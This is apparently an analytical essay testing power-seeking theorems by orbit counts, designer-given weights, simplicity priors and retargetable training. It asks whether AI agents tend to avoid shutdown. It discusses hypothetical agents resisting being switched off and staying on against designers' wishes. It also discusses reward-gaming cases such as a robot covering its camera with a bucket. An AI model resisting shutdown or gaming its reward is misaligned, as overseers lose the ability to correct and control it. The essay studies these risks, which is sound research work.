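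Carlsmith's position is closer to treating a count as a rough starting point. How much the starting point matters depends on how specific the later evidence is. Suppose we start by giving equal weight to candy and to each of 99 outcomes that require waiting. Evidence that is ten times as likely when candy is the favourite as when any other outcome is would lower the probability of waiting only from 99 to 91 per cent.

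Now suppose instead that someone inspects the agent and reports its favourite outcome. The report is right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise names one of the other outcomes at random. If it names candy, the probability that candy really is the favourite is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{100}\times 0.9}{\frac{1}{100}\times 0.9+\frac{99}{100}\times\frac{0.1}{99}}=0.9$$

The probability of waiting is then only 10 per cent. It would be the same with 10^196 outcomes, because adding outcomes reduces the chance that candy is the favourite and the chance that a mistaken report names candy by the same factor. A single piece of evidence can therefore outweigh a very large count, provided that it singles out one outcome.

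A designer's intention might be evidence of this kind, if designers can reliably give a system the goal they have in mind. Turner and colleagues warn that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

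## Replace equal weights with those of human-given goals

When people choose a reward function, they never consider most of its permutations. The usual score in Pac-Man goes up when the player eats a dot. A permuted version might arbitrarily give its highest reward to one screen and its lowest to a screen that differs only in the position of a ghost. Nobody would ask for that, but an orbit count gives it the same weight as the real score. The simplest correction is to give such goals a weight of zero and count the ones that remain.

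### Counting only plausible goals

Suppose the designers in the candy example would only specify three of the six goals: 3, 2, 1; 3, 1, 2; and 2, 3, 1 (in the order candy, chocolate, hug). Two of these three favour taking the candy, so most goals no longer favour waiting, even though the environment hasn't changed. Swapping candy and chocolate turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 3, 1, which is on the designers' list, but it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 3, 2, which isn't.

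Turner has given a condition that rules this out. Let G be the set of plausible goals, A the smaller set of options and B the larger, and let φ be a swap that turns A into part of B. Every plausible goal that favours A must then have a plausible counterpart after the swap:

$$R\in G\ \text{ and }\ V_R(A)>V_R(B)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi R\in G$$

If this holds, the earlier proof works inside G, and at least as many plausible members of each orbit favour B as favour A. If B contains n separate copies of A and the condition holds for all n swaps, B does at least as well as A for a share n/(n + 1) of the plausible members. Designers can add any number of goals that favour B without breaking the condition, but each goal they add that favours A needs its own counterpart.

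Rewards built from observed features often fail the condition, because a formula with a few terms can't assign an independent number to every state. Turner thinks assigning rewards that freely is practically impossible in an environment with a trillion states. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor of ten squares. It can stay on any of them, but square 1 is a dock that switches it off for good. If the rewards 1 to 10 can go on the squares in any order, there are 3,628,800 arrangements, and under average reward, staying out of the dock is optimal in nine tenths of them.

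Suppose the reward has to rise or fall steadily with distance from the dock. Only two of the 3,628,800 arrangements do that, and the one that falls with distance sends the robot into the dock. Swapping the dock's reward with that of any other square would break the order, so none of the nine swaps behind the figure of nine tenths meets Turner's condition. Reversing the rewards along the whole corridor does meet it, but the guarantee drops to one half. (In the gridworld with coordinates as features, no permutation of the two weights worked.) Every plausible goal keeps the robot running if the designers would only ever reward distance from the dock, and switches it off if they would only ever reward closeness.

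Turner expected the condition to hold in the situations that matter, because he thought people can specify a wide range of objectives. That may be right for some systems, but it is a claim about designers that doesn't follow from the theorem.

### A precedent in the theory of search

Researchers in optimisation have argued about the same kind of averaging since the 1990s. A black-box search algorithm looks for the best point of an unknown function by trying points one at a time and seeing only their values. In 1995 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the first "no free lunch" theorem for these algorithms, showing that all those that never try a point twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions on a fixed finite set of points. Some researchers compared the theorem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and others thought it trivial, according to McDermott's 2019 review,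 *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*.

Suppose one of three boxes holds a prize. One algorithm opens the boxes in the order 1, 2, 3 and another in the order 2, 3, 1. If each box is equally likely to hold the prize, both algorithms need two tries on average. If nobody puts the prize in box 1, and boxes 2 and 3 are equally likely, the first algorithm needs 2.5 tries on average and the second needs 1.5.

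Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that all algorithms have the same average performance over a set of functions, on every measure of performance, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that the set contains every permutation of each of its members. The three possible positions of the prize form a closed set, but removing one of them leaves a set that is not closed.

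This still gives every function in the set the same weight. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, allowed any probabilities and proved that the tie holds if and only if all members of each orbit are equally likely. This condition, called exchangeability of the prior over functions, is also needed to read an orbit count as a probability.

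They also prove that no weaker condition is enough. Suppose f and g are permutations of each other, but f is more likely. One algorithm tries the points in a fixed order, and a second uses a permuted order chosen so that it gets the same sequence of values on g as the first gets on f. If an algorithm scores 1 for producing that exact sequence and 0 otherwise, the first algorithm's average score is the probability of f and the second's is the probability of g, so the averages differ.

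### How often is a set closed?

In an earlier paper, *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold* (2003), Igel and Toussaint counted the closed sets. For example, there are eight functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three points, and so 2^8 − 1 = 255 non-empty sets of functions. Permuting the points doesn't change how many of them have the value 1, so the functions fall into four orbits, with zero, one, two or three 1s. A closed set contains all or none of each orbit, so there are 2^4 − 1 = 15 non-empty closed sets, about 6 per cent of the total. With eight points, the fraction is about 10^−74.

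The conclusion that a realistic set of functions is almost certainly not closed assumes that all 255 sets are equally likely. Someone who rejects equal weights on goals can't consistently assume this, because it puts equal weights on sets of goals. McDermott reports a similar objection by Whitley and Watson, that any particular set, including whatever set of applications we care about, has a vanishingly small chance of being picked at random.

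Igel and Toussaint also gave an argument that avoids this problem. Suppose some points are neighbours and others aren't, and that none of the functions we care about has its highest and lowest values at neighbouring points. This set of functions isn't closed under permutation, because some permutation moves those two values onto neighbouring points. The same is true if we limit how many local minima a function may have. Both arguments also apply to goals. If designers would never give the best and worst possible rewards to two nearly identical camera images, the set of goals they might specify isn't closed under permutation of the images.

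Some permutations do keep us within the realistic set, and they are easy to confuse with the rest. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. No-free-lunch results require permuting the lengths of the trips, but McDermott describes an argument that they apply to this problem because relabelling the cities always gives another problem of the same kind. With five cities, there are 120 relabellings and 12 different round trips. We could rearrange the lengths of those trips in about 479 million ways, most of which wouldn't match any map.

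Similarly, if we swap two addresses in a delivery robot's goal, we get another goal that someone might give it. But the place where it shuts down isn't an address, so no swap of addresses moves the highest reward onto shutdown or away from it. These permutations preserve plausibility, but we can't use them to determine whether the robot will let us turn it off.

### What the search researchers concluded

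Most algorithm researchers decided that the no-free-lunch theorem had little bearing on practice. *Conditions that Obviate the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* reports that they largely ignored it, and adds that its conditions are easily shown to fail for many common problems. Igel, in a later review, *No Free Lunch Theorems*, argues that real problem classes don't meet the preconditions. McDermott thinks many researchers have probably settled on the view that realistic functions never form a closed set, and he knows of no case in which anyone used the theorems to demonstrate a practical limit on performance. Researchers still study the gap between the theorem and practice. Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, asks when an average over a closed set stops reflecting benchmark results.

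But Igel and Toussaint wrote that the failure of closure ensures only the possibility of a "free appetizer", meaning that some algorithms differ on some measure of performance, perhaps by very little. Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, likewise objected that knowing a set isn't closed doesn't tell us how much better any algorithm will do. Igel also discusses Droste, Jansen and Wegener's theorem that for any function an algorithm handles well, there are a great many closely related functions, not much more complicated, that it handles badly.

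The same caution applies to goals, and more strongly. In the search theorems the tie is exact, so a small departure from equal weights can break it. In the orbit theorems one side only has to be at least as large as the other, and it is often larger. Suppose candy, chocolate and the hug can each have a reward of 0 or 1. Only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of goals are closed under permutation, but 191 of them satisfy Turner's condition for the swap of candy and chocolate. (This count gives us no reason to think that the designers' own set is one of the 191.) So a critic who shows that human goals aren't closed under permutation has blocked the general proof, but still has to show that the majority disappears.

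### How uneven the weights can be

Designers are more likely to specify some goals than others, and these differences are a matter of degree. We can ask how uneven the weights can become before there is no longer a majority.

Suppose an orbit splits N to 1 in favour of the larger set of options, and no member is more than K times as likely as any other. If q is the probability of the least likely member, each goal that favours the larger set has a probability of at least q, and each goal that favours the smaller set has a probability of at most Kq. With N goals on one side for each goal on the other, the odds on the larger set are at least

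$$\frac{N q}{K q}=\frac{N}{K}$$

In the candy example N is 2, so waiting is at least as likely as taking candy if no goal is more than twice as likely as another. With 99 outcomes after waiting, this holds as long as K, the largest ratio between the goals' probabilities, is no more than 99. If K is 10, the odds of waiting are at least 99 to 10, which is a probability of at least about 91 per cent.

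K can exceed even the pixel-flipping agent's N of about 10^196, because K is a ratio and has no upper limit if some goals have a probability of zero. The proof also works if we compare each goal that favours the smaller set with the average of its N counterparts, so a few counterparts with zero probability barely weaken the result. But if nobody would specify any of the counterparts, even a very large N doesn't help.

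A second bound uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For a finite list of goals, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each goal. If the larger set makes up at least a share p of every orbit, then every exchangeable prior gives that set a probability of at least p. A prior at distance d from an exchangeable one must therefore give it at least p − d.

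Here are both bounds for three priors over the six goals in the candy example. In the second and third priors, the high-probability goal favours taking the candy, and the other five are equally likely.

| Probability of one candy goal | Probability of each other goal | Bound from K | Bound from distance | Actual probability of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
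| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.08 |

In the second row, the favoured goal is about 2.1 times as likely as each of the others, which is slightly too much for the first bound to guarantee a majority. The second bound guarantees one, because the distance from equal weights is only 0.13. In the third row, neither bound guarantees a majority, and waiting has a probability of only 0.08. All three priors are over the same orbit in the same environment, where the count is four goals to two.

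These bounds show how much someone assumes by relying on an orbit count. Designers may prefer some permutations to others, but the person must believe that these preferences are weak compared with the size of the majority. That is hard to believe for goals that people choose on purpose.

### Thorstad's objection about designers

In the longer 2024 version of his paper, Thorstad objected that power-seeking theorems in general leave out designers, and he called them "designer-neutral". We want to know what will happen given the choices people will make when they build AI systems. A theorem that assumes nothing about those choices can show at most that designers should use some judgment. Wolpert and Macready said something close to this about their own result, which they took as a reason to fit the algorithm to the problem.

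Thorstad then distinguished two readings of "most". The internal reading concerns how a given agent will behave. On this reading, the count of permuted reward functions is irrelevant, because an agent acts on the rewards it has. This is true even if the agent is unsure of its rewards, because its probabilities already include that uncertainty.

The external reading concerns the agents that designers could easily have built instead, which makes the count relevant. But, as Thorstad pointed out, this reading assumes that people have very little control over the rewards they set, and nobody has argued for that.

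Thorstad illustrates the point with a person who could help an old lady, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. In the 2026 version, he assigns these outcomes values of 1, −100, −150 and −500. Only six of the 24 ways to rearrange the four values make helping her the best choice. We don't infer from this that the person would probably harm her, or was lucky to end up with values that favour helping. Adding more crimes to the list would lower the share without making the person more dangerous.

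The example works because we know a lot about how people acquire their values. We know less about how well designers can give values to an AI system, and a defender of the theorems can reply that this is the source of the danger.

### Is a safe goal hard to specify?

Turner and colleagues make that reply when they warn that a safe reward function may be hard to specify, even for designers who try. Thorstad responds that this might be true, but someone has to argue for it.

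A 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad also discusses, might supply such an argument. They divide the universe into regions, each containing bits that an agent can use up for energy or set to 1. The agent gives each region a weight and wants as many 1s as possible in the regions with high weights. If it gives no weight to the region where humans live, it uses up everything there. Thorstad objects that nothing in the model makes that weight low, and that designers could set it high.

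But in the model, an agent that gives the human region a high weight doesn't leave the region alone either. It sets many of the bits there to 1 and uses up the rest, without caring about anything the inhabitants care about. So increasing the weight isn't enough to make this agent safe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that human preferences are complicated and unlikely to match the agent's, but Thorstad is right that their theorems don't establish this.

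Thorstad is more optimistic about recent systems. He can easily see how a goal could go badly wrong if designers had to write it as a formula, but he thinks language models understand instructions well enough to fill in what the designers left out. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the mistake when asked about it, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do when pursuing the goal.

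### A model of designers' mistakes

We can make the disagreement more precise with a simple model of error. Suppose designers intend a goal that favours the smaller set of options, such as one that makes shutdown optimal. With probability 1 − e they succeed. With probability e something goes wrong, and the agent gets a random member of the orbit, with each member equally likely (including, by luck, the intended one). If the larger set wins a share s of the orbit, the agent favours it with probability

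$$e\times s$$

The priors in the last two rows of the table above have this form. If the designers intend candy to be worth 3, chocolate 2 and the hug 1, an error rate of 12 per cent gives that goal a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.02. Waiting then has a probability of 0.12 × 2/3 = 0.08. The row with 0.3 and 0.14 requires an error rate of 84 per cent. Waiting is more likely than not only when the error rate is above 75 per cent.

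As with the report on the agent's favourite outcome, adding outcomes makes little difference. Since s can't exceed 1, the probability of waiting can't exceed the error rate, e. When e is 12 per cent, going from two outcomes after waiting to a trillion raises that probability from 8 per cent to just under 12.

A low error rate may not be reassuring, though. If designers build ten such agents, each with an independent 8 per cent chance of waiting, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one will wait. When a single failure would be a disaster, even a small e might be too high. But that argument depends on an estimate of how often designers fail, which has to come from experience with real systems.

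The model also spreads errors evenly over the orbit, which is its least realistic part. Suppose candy is the intended favourite, the 99 other outcomes are ranked below it, and a typical mistake swaps two adjacent outcomes. Only one of the 99 possible swaps, the one between first and second place, stops candy being the favourite. If all these swaps are equally likely, an error leads the agent to wait with probability 1/99, compared with 99/100 when errors are spread evenly over the orbit.

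Real mistakes don't look much like either kind. Thorstad mentions a system meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the top of the red brick when the system let go, and it learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall. In another of his examples, an agent that had to minimise the number of tomatoes that visibly needed water put a bucket over its head. In both cases the designers rewarded something that usually went along with what they wanted. The resulting goal looked sensible but differed from the intended one in a particular situation, rather than reshuffling rewards among unrelated states.

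Mistakes like these can mostly favour the same outcome. If the designers of a delivery robot reward it for every parcel it delivers but forget to reward it for stopping when told to, the robot does better by staying on as long as there are parcels left to deliver. Every error of this kind favours avoiding shutdown, so s is 1 even if the robot has only one place to go. If the designers of a cleaning robot penalise it for each vase it breaks but forget to reward it for cleaning, no choice does better than being switched off. A robot that is off breaks nothing, so s is 0 for this kind of error.

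Turner and colleagues could be right that a safe goal may be hard to specify, but the orbit count would still be poor evidence for it. A record of the reward functions people have written for similar tasks would be better evidence, if it showed how often those functions went wrong and whether the faulty ones made it worthwhile to resist shutdown.

### When structure makes the conclusion stronger

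So far, replacing equal weights with human-given ones has mostly weakened the case for expecting agents to keep their options open, but it can also strengthen it. Turner gives an example of this in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources and fight an opponent. He imagines a designer who trains an agent by rewarding it at the end of each game with a weighted sum of the resources it still holds. Only the weights in the sum vary, while the opponent and the training method stay fixed.

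If all the weights are zero, every game earns the same reward, so the agent learns nothing and soon loses. If all are negative, Turner expects the agent to throw away its resources, collect no more and then not care whether it loses. But if even one weight is positive, the agent should learn to gather as much of that resource as possible, which requires staying alive.

With two resources, such as minerals and gas, permuting the weights only swaps them. Weights of 1 and −1 become −1 and 1, and the agent hoards gas instead of minerals, but it tries to survive in both cases. The same is true of any other pair with a positive weight, so every goal in such a pair's orbit favours survival. Turner's condition then holds automatically, because these orbits contain no goal that favours dying and would need a counterpart. How we weight the goals within an orbit also makes no difference. We only need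 to know whether the designer will make at least one weight positive, and someone who wants an agent to collect resources presumably will.

Turner makes a similar prediction for Minecraft. The reward is a weighted sum of the iron ore and coal the agent has stored in chests near its starting point after two days of game time. With a positive weight, he expects the agent to learn to stay alive, provided training works well enough for it to discover the reward.

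These are predictions about training that Turner didn't test experimentally. They are plausible because we can see what the rewards are for and how the agent would earn them. An agent that wants minerals at the end of the game has to reach the end of the game, and Turner acknowledged that we can work this out without a theorem about permutations.

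## Try the count against a preference for simple goals

Turner's StarCraft reward is a short weighted sum, so a designer could write it in one line of code. A goal that assigned an unrelated number to every possible screen would need an enormous table. If goals that are easy to write down are more likely than others, the members of an orbit aren't equally likely, and we can calculate how much difference that makes.

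A simplicity prior turns this preference into numbers. Choose a programming language, and let K(R) be the length in bits of the shortest program that takes a state as input and returns its reward under R. This length is known as the Kolmogorov complexity of R. The prior is

$$P(R)\propto 2^{-K(R)}$$

so each extra bit halves a goal's probability. (The total stays finite as long as no complete program is also the beginning of a longer one.)

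A prior that favors goals with short programs is very far from exchangeable. There are about 2^8,529 ways to assign a thousand different rewards to a thousand states, but fewer than 2^8,500 programs shorter than 8,500 bits, so fewer than one arrangement in 500 million has a program that short. But if the states are numbered, a very short program can make the reward rise with the number. The prior therefore gives a few goals in the orbit a relatively high probability and a vast number almost none.

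### A language with eight goals

We can see how this affects a count by using a language small enough to list. Suppose an agent can switch itself off or stay on, and if it stays on it can settle in any of seven states. Engineers label the eight final states with the codes 000 to 111, which we can also read as the numbers 0 to 7.

The language has one one-bit program, which returns the state's code as its reward. It also has seven four-bit programs, each consisting of a 1 and a three-bit key other than 000. These programs flip the bits of the code wherever the key has a 1 and return the result. With the key 001, for example, state 111 gets a reward of 6 and state 110 gets 7.

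The eight programs specify goals with different favourite states. All eight goals belong to the same orbit, whose other members have no program in this language and so get no probability. The one-bit goal has a weight of 1/2, and the other seven have 1/16 each. Dividing by the total weight gives probabilities of 8/15 for the one-bit goal and 1/15 for each of the other seven.

Suppose the engineers gave shutdown the code 111. The one-bit goal then favours shutdown and the other seven favour staying on. Under average reward, the orbit count gives staying on 7/8, but the simplicity prior gives it a probability of only 7/15, or about 0.47.

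### Turner's lower bound

Turner proved a general result about simplicity priors in the post that contains the Minesweeper comparison. He argued that a program needn't be contrived to click on a mine. Any program that picks a safe tile can be given an extra instruction that swaps the tile's row and column. The new program is only slightly longer, and it picks the mirror-image tile, which must hide a mine if the original tile doesn't.

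He applied the same idea to goals. As before, let A be the smaller set of options, B the larger, and φ a swap that turns A into part of B. Let c be the number of extra bits it takes to turn a program for a reward function into a program for the permuted version. Then

$$P(\text{goals that strictly favour }B)\;\geq\;2^{-c}\,P(\text{goals that strictly favour }A)$$

The proof has four steps.

1. If R strictly favours A, then φR strictly favours B. This is the pairing used in the orbit theorems.
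2. Take the shortest program for R and add c bits that apply φ to the state before the old program runs. The result is a program for φR, so K(φR) ≤ K(R) + c.
3. It follows that P(φR) ≥ 2^−c P(R).
4. The swap never turns two goals into the same goal. We can therefore add up step 3 over every goal that favours A, and the total on the left is at most the probability of all goals that favour B.

In the eight-goal language, φ could flip the last bit of the code, which swaps 111 with 110. This flip turns the one-bit program into a four-bit program, so c is 3. The theorem then guarantees that staying on has a probability of at least 1/8 × 8/15 = 1/15. The bound holds because the goal with the key 001 alone has a probability of 1/15.

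If every goal with a positive probability favours one of the two sets, we can rewrite the theorem as a probability of at least 1/(1 + 2^c) for the larger set. This bound is the familiar one half when c is 0 and one ninth when c is 3. Turner explained that he couldn't prove the larger set is always at least as likely, because some languages might make goals that favour the smaller set especially easy to express.

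### How long is the extra program?

The bound is useful only if c is small. Turner's proof sketch obtained φ with a program that checks the permutations of the states one by one until it finds one that meets the theorem's conditions. The same code would work for any environment, so Turner originally described its length as a "reasonably small" constant.

Rohin Shah made a similar claim in his Alignment Newsletter. He cautioned that the permuted goals might be very unlikely, but added that a simplicity prior wouldn't resolve the question, because such a search could produce a power-seeking goal with "only slightly higher complexity". In the discussion of the pixel-flipping agent, a commenter asked whether the results would hold under a more realistic prior than the uniform one. Shah replied that for every goal that doesn't seek power, one could prove that N others do, each at most a small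 constant more complex.

Ofer, in *All of Ofer's Comments + Replies*, objected that the search program has to contain a description of the whole environment, because it has to test each permutation against that environment. Its length is therefore not a constant, and it has no upper limit. Even for a very simple environment, Ofer expected the program to need far more than 100 bits. At exactly 100 bits, the factor in the theorem is

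$$2^{-100}\approx 8\times10^{-31}$$

A hundred bits is only about twelve characters of ordinary text. Even for a small environment with 20 states, two actions and no randomness, a plain table of where each action leads takes about 173 bits.

Shah answered, "I retract the original claim." He left his first comment up with a note that it was wrong, but he still thought similar results would probably hold in practice, though the case for them was weaker and the effect would be too. A correction under Turner's post makes the same point as Ofer. The search had received the environment as an input that didn't count toward program length, and if inputs don't count, every string has a short program that copies it from the input. The proof's bound is therefore weaker for more complex environments.

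Turner instead replied to Ofer that the discussion was about a broader class of environments than Markov decision processes, and that goals over histories of actions and observations can be simple without any search. For example, a goal can assign a utility of 1 if the agent takes a particular action at a particular time, after a particular history, and 0 otherwise. For the first move there is no earlier history to describe, so the program can be very short. "Flip the first pixel" and "flip the second pixel" are about equally short, though pursuing one kills the agent and pursuing the other keeps it alive. The orbit count was already balanced for goals of this kind. Turner's examples show that simple goals can favour any first move, which supports his conclusion that such goals have no overall tendency, but they don't repair the bound for goals about states or observations.

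### Cheaper ways to write the swap

Ofer is right that no one small constant works everywhere, but a program can obtain a permutation without searching for it. Under average reward, we can turn a goal that favours shutdown into one that doesn't by swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and one other state where the agent can stay. The program only has to name those two states, which takes about 20 bits each if there are a million states, plus a few bits for the instruction to swap them. Ignoring those few bits, the factor is 2^−40, or about 10^−12. This is tiny, and it shrinks as the number of states grows, but it is much larger than 2^−100.

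Sometimes the labels allow an even shorter description of the swap. If one bit of the code records whether the agent is in the left or the right room, and the remaining bits are the same for matching positions, flipping that one bit exchanges the rooms. This instruction is equally short however many positions the rooms contain.

We could also leave out the description of the environment when we measure the length of a program for a goal. That might suit an agent that already has a detailed model of its surroundings, since the program could refer to the model. The length of the search code would then be a constant, as Turner first said, but probably not a small one, because code that lists permutations and checks the theorem's conditions is unlikely to fit into twelve characters.

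### Why a large orbit doesn't help

The factor 2^−c is the penalty for only one permuted goal, and a large environment has many. With 10^196 permutations, even a severe penalty on each might not matter.

The trouble is that a program has to say which permutation it uses. Singling out one of N possibilities takes about log₂ N bits. If c is now the length of the part that all these programs share, each permuted goal has a probability of at least 2^−(c + log₂ N) times that of the original. Suppose the N permuted goals are all different. Adding them up gives

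$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(\phi_iR)\;\geq\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}2^{-(c+\log_2 N)}P(R)\;=\;N\cdot\frac{1}{N}\cdot2^{-c}P(R)\;=\;2^{-c}P(R)$$

In the earlier N/K bound, the largest ratio between probabilities, K, grows as fast as the number of goals, N, so N cancels and the guarantee is no better for a million permutations than for one. For the pixel-flipping agent, specifying one of 10^196 permutations takes about 651 bits, which makes each permuted goal 10^196 times less likely than the original.

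Giving some permutations shorter names doesn't get around this, because the others then need longer ones. If no name is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^−length over all the names is at most 1.

Ofer had raised this problem before the one about describing the environment. If a permutation takes n bits to specify, having N permutations helps only when n is less than log₂ N, which Ofer thought impossible. Shah agreed that he should have added a term of order log N. He first explained it as specifying how many times to apply the permutation. After Ofer pointed out that these permutations undo themselves when applied twice, Shah explained it instead as finding the kth permutation that meets the conditions. Shah, who had not yet accepted the objection about the environment, still thought that power-seeking would be only a little less probable than the alternative, and that the true figure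 could well be higher.

In the eight-goal language, the seven goals that favour staying on have a total probability of 7/15, against 8/15 for the single goal that favours shutdown. Lengthening the codes and keys to 20 bits gives about a million final states. All but one of the goals then favour staying on, and the orbit count rises to 99.9999 per cent. But each of those goals now takes 21 bits, which offsets their greater number and keeps their total probability just under one half.

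### A weak bound is not a low probability

The theorem gives only a lower bound, and a bound of 8 × 10^−31 is compatible with a true probability of 1 per cent or 99 per cent, so none of this shows that simple goals rarely favour keeping options open. Ofer made the same distinction in an edit, saying that the power-seeking goals might be more probable, even though the proof sketch doesn't show that they are.

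Turner thought his bound was very loose, for several reasons. It counts only the power-seeking goals that we get by permuting another goal, and it assumes that a program can compute them only by starting from that other goal. In the candy example, this means writing "reward chocolate" as "reward candy, then swap candy and chocolate", though a direct program would be about as short as the one for "reward candy". The proof also uses only one permutation, when many would work and some are probably simple, and it doesn't account for how many more options the larger set contains.

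These are good reasons to expect the true probability to exceed the bound, but they don't establish by how much. Turner suspected that the bound might be too low by several orders of magnitude or more. If c is 100, raising the bound by six orders of magnitude still leaves a factor below 10^−24. He also suggested that the power-seeking goals might have a significant share of the probability, which is plausible but would need a separate argument. The number of permutations isn't enough to show this, since most permutations of a large set of states take a great many bits to describe.

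A commenter on Turner's post proposed a use for even a weak bound. We may care more about how power-seeking goals compare with the goals people actually want an AI to have than about how they compare with all other goals. The goals people want might be very complicated. Suppose the simplest goal that favours the smaller set is 20 bits shorter than the simplest goal people want, and c is 15. The simplest power-seeking goal is then at least 5 bits shorter than the simplest goal people want, and so at least 32 times as likely.

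Turner liked the idea but pointed out that the simplest reward function is probably a constant, which makes every action optimal and stays the same when permuted. The comparison therefore has to start from the simplest goal that favors some actions over others. It also needs a gap larger than c. Such a gap could well exist if human values take thousands of bits to describe, but the theorem doesn't establish this claim about human values. The comparison is also between individual goals, so we would still have to add up all the goals of each kind.

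### The same states with different labels

So far, shutdown has had the code 111 in the eight-goal language. Suppose the engineers had instead given shutdown the code 000 and moved the old 000 state to 111. The one-bit goal would then give shutdown the lowest reward, and only the goal with the key 111 would give it the highest. The probability of staying on would rise from 7/15 to 14/15, or about 0.93, even though the agent's options and the programs would be the same.

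| Code for shutdown | What the shortest goal favours | Orbit count for staying on | Probability of staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | shutdown | 7/8 | 7/15 |
| 000 | staying on | 7/8 | 14/15 |

We could get the same reversal by keeping the labels and changing the language, so that the one-bit program returns 7 minus the code. Changing the language can change Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of an interpreter that runs programs from one language in the other. But in this example, a difference of three bits is enough to reverse the majority.

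Turner noted that the orbit theorems also apply to a simplicity prior taken as a whole, so most of its permuted versions favour the larger set. We can check this by trying all eight codes for shutdown. Staying on has a probability of 14/15 under seven of them and 7/15 under the other, 111. The average is 7/8, the same as the orbit count. So the count would be the right forecast if the engineers assigned the codes at random, but engineers don't usually do that, and many would use 0 for "off".

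Realistic encodings can also leave it unclear whether a simple goal would favour shutdown. Suppose a robot's state is its camera image, and the image is completely black only when the robot is off. A goal that rewards the total brightness of the image favours staying on, while a goal that rewards darkness favours shutdown. The programs for these goals differ by little more than a minus sign, so we can't tell which of the two to expect just from knowing that the robot has a simple goal.

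Program length may also be the wrong measure for neural networks. Belrose, who was studying in what sense networks favour simple functions, wrote, "I would be shocked if it has anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity." Turner's proof would still work with a different measure, because only its second and third steps mention program length. It needs a limit on how much less likely a goal becomes when we permute it. For a network, that limit would depend on how easily training produces the permuted goal, which we can't measure by counting the bits in a program.

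## Apply the test to a trained model

Engineers choose a reward function, training environments and a starting neural network, and training then adjusts the network's weights so that it earns more reward. If the trained network has a goal, nobody wrote it in directly, and it may differ from the reward function. In an orbit count, we could therefore permute either the reward function used in training or the goal of the trained network.

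### Permuting what goes into training

Turner and Tadepalli permute the input. They treat a training process as a procedure that takes a parameter θ and produces each outcome with some probability. The parameter might be a reward function, but any settings that we can permute will do. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that the process leads to an outcome in the set A. The process is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ such that, for every θ,

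$$p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\ \Longrightarrow\ p(A\mid\phi\theta)<p(B\mid\phi\theta)$$

The orbits now consist of parameters instead of goals, but the pairing works as before. So does the bound of n/(n + 1), when n permutations redirect the process to B and never produce the same parameter. (As with designers' goals, each permuted parameter has to be one we are willing to count.)

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" gives an example with no reward function. A dial has six settings, where setting 1 sends Pac-Man into a ghost and the other five keep him alive. Swapping setting 1 with any other turns death into survival, so Pac-Man survives at five of the six settings in the orbit. The paper contrasts this with a "stubborn" process that kills him at every setting. Permuting the settings can't change that outcome, so the process isn't retargetable and the theorem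 doesn't apply to it.

But if the factory ships every dial set to 1, Pac-Man always dies, even though five settings in six would have saved him.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords and other items. Learning algorithms long struggled with the game because rewards are so rare. The player can move up, down, left or right, or jump.

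Suppose first that each opening move has its own reward. A process that picks the move with the highest reward will pick something other than "down" in four fifths of any orbit with distinct rewards. The same four-to-one bound provably holds for a simple learning algorithm that tries moves, records the rewards and settles on the move that looks best.

Now suppose that every opening move except "down" kills the player. A process that we can retarget across opening moves will usually select a fatal move. One that we can retarget across final outcomes will usually go down the ladder and survive, because most outcomes lie beyond the ladder. The two processes have opposite tendencies in the same game, so we need to know what a training process responds to before we can use the theorem.

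They also ask whether a trained agent will leave the first room. After 1,000 steps, far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it, so if the reward depends on the screen at that point, a perfect optimiser would leave under most reward functions. Real algorithms may not. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the room, whichever items its reward favoured. Permuting those rewards can't make it leave, so in this respect it is like the process that always picks death. Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for games with rare rewards, explores much better and is probably retargetable.

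For an algorithm that can explore a few nearby rooms, they describe swapping the value of a key, which is in the first room, with the value of a sword, which is outside. If the agent stays for the key, the swap should send it out for the sword. But their list of possible inventories includes holding both. When both items have positive values, the pair is worth more than the key alone, so an agent able to collect both should leave the first room under every such reward function. We can then predict the behaviour without counting permutations, as in Turner's StarCraft example.

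Turner and Tadepalli infer from the contrast between DQN and Go-Explore that better algorithms are generally more retargetable. They wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning agents were not yet a danger because they couldn't learn the complicated actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes. They expected this to change, and speculated that advanced training would produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function. Capability matters to the argument because an agent that can't resist shutdown under any reward function won't resist it under the one it has. But greater capability only widens the range of behaviour that some reward function would produce, so we still need to know which reward functions people will use.

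### Who sets the parameters?

When θ is a reward function, a person usually chooses it, so equal weights on its permutations have the problems already described for human-given goals. Other parts of the process are set at random, and equal weights can be exactly right for those parts.

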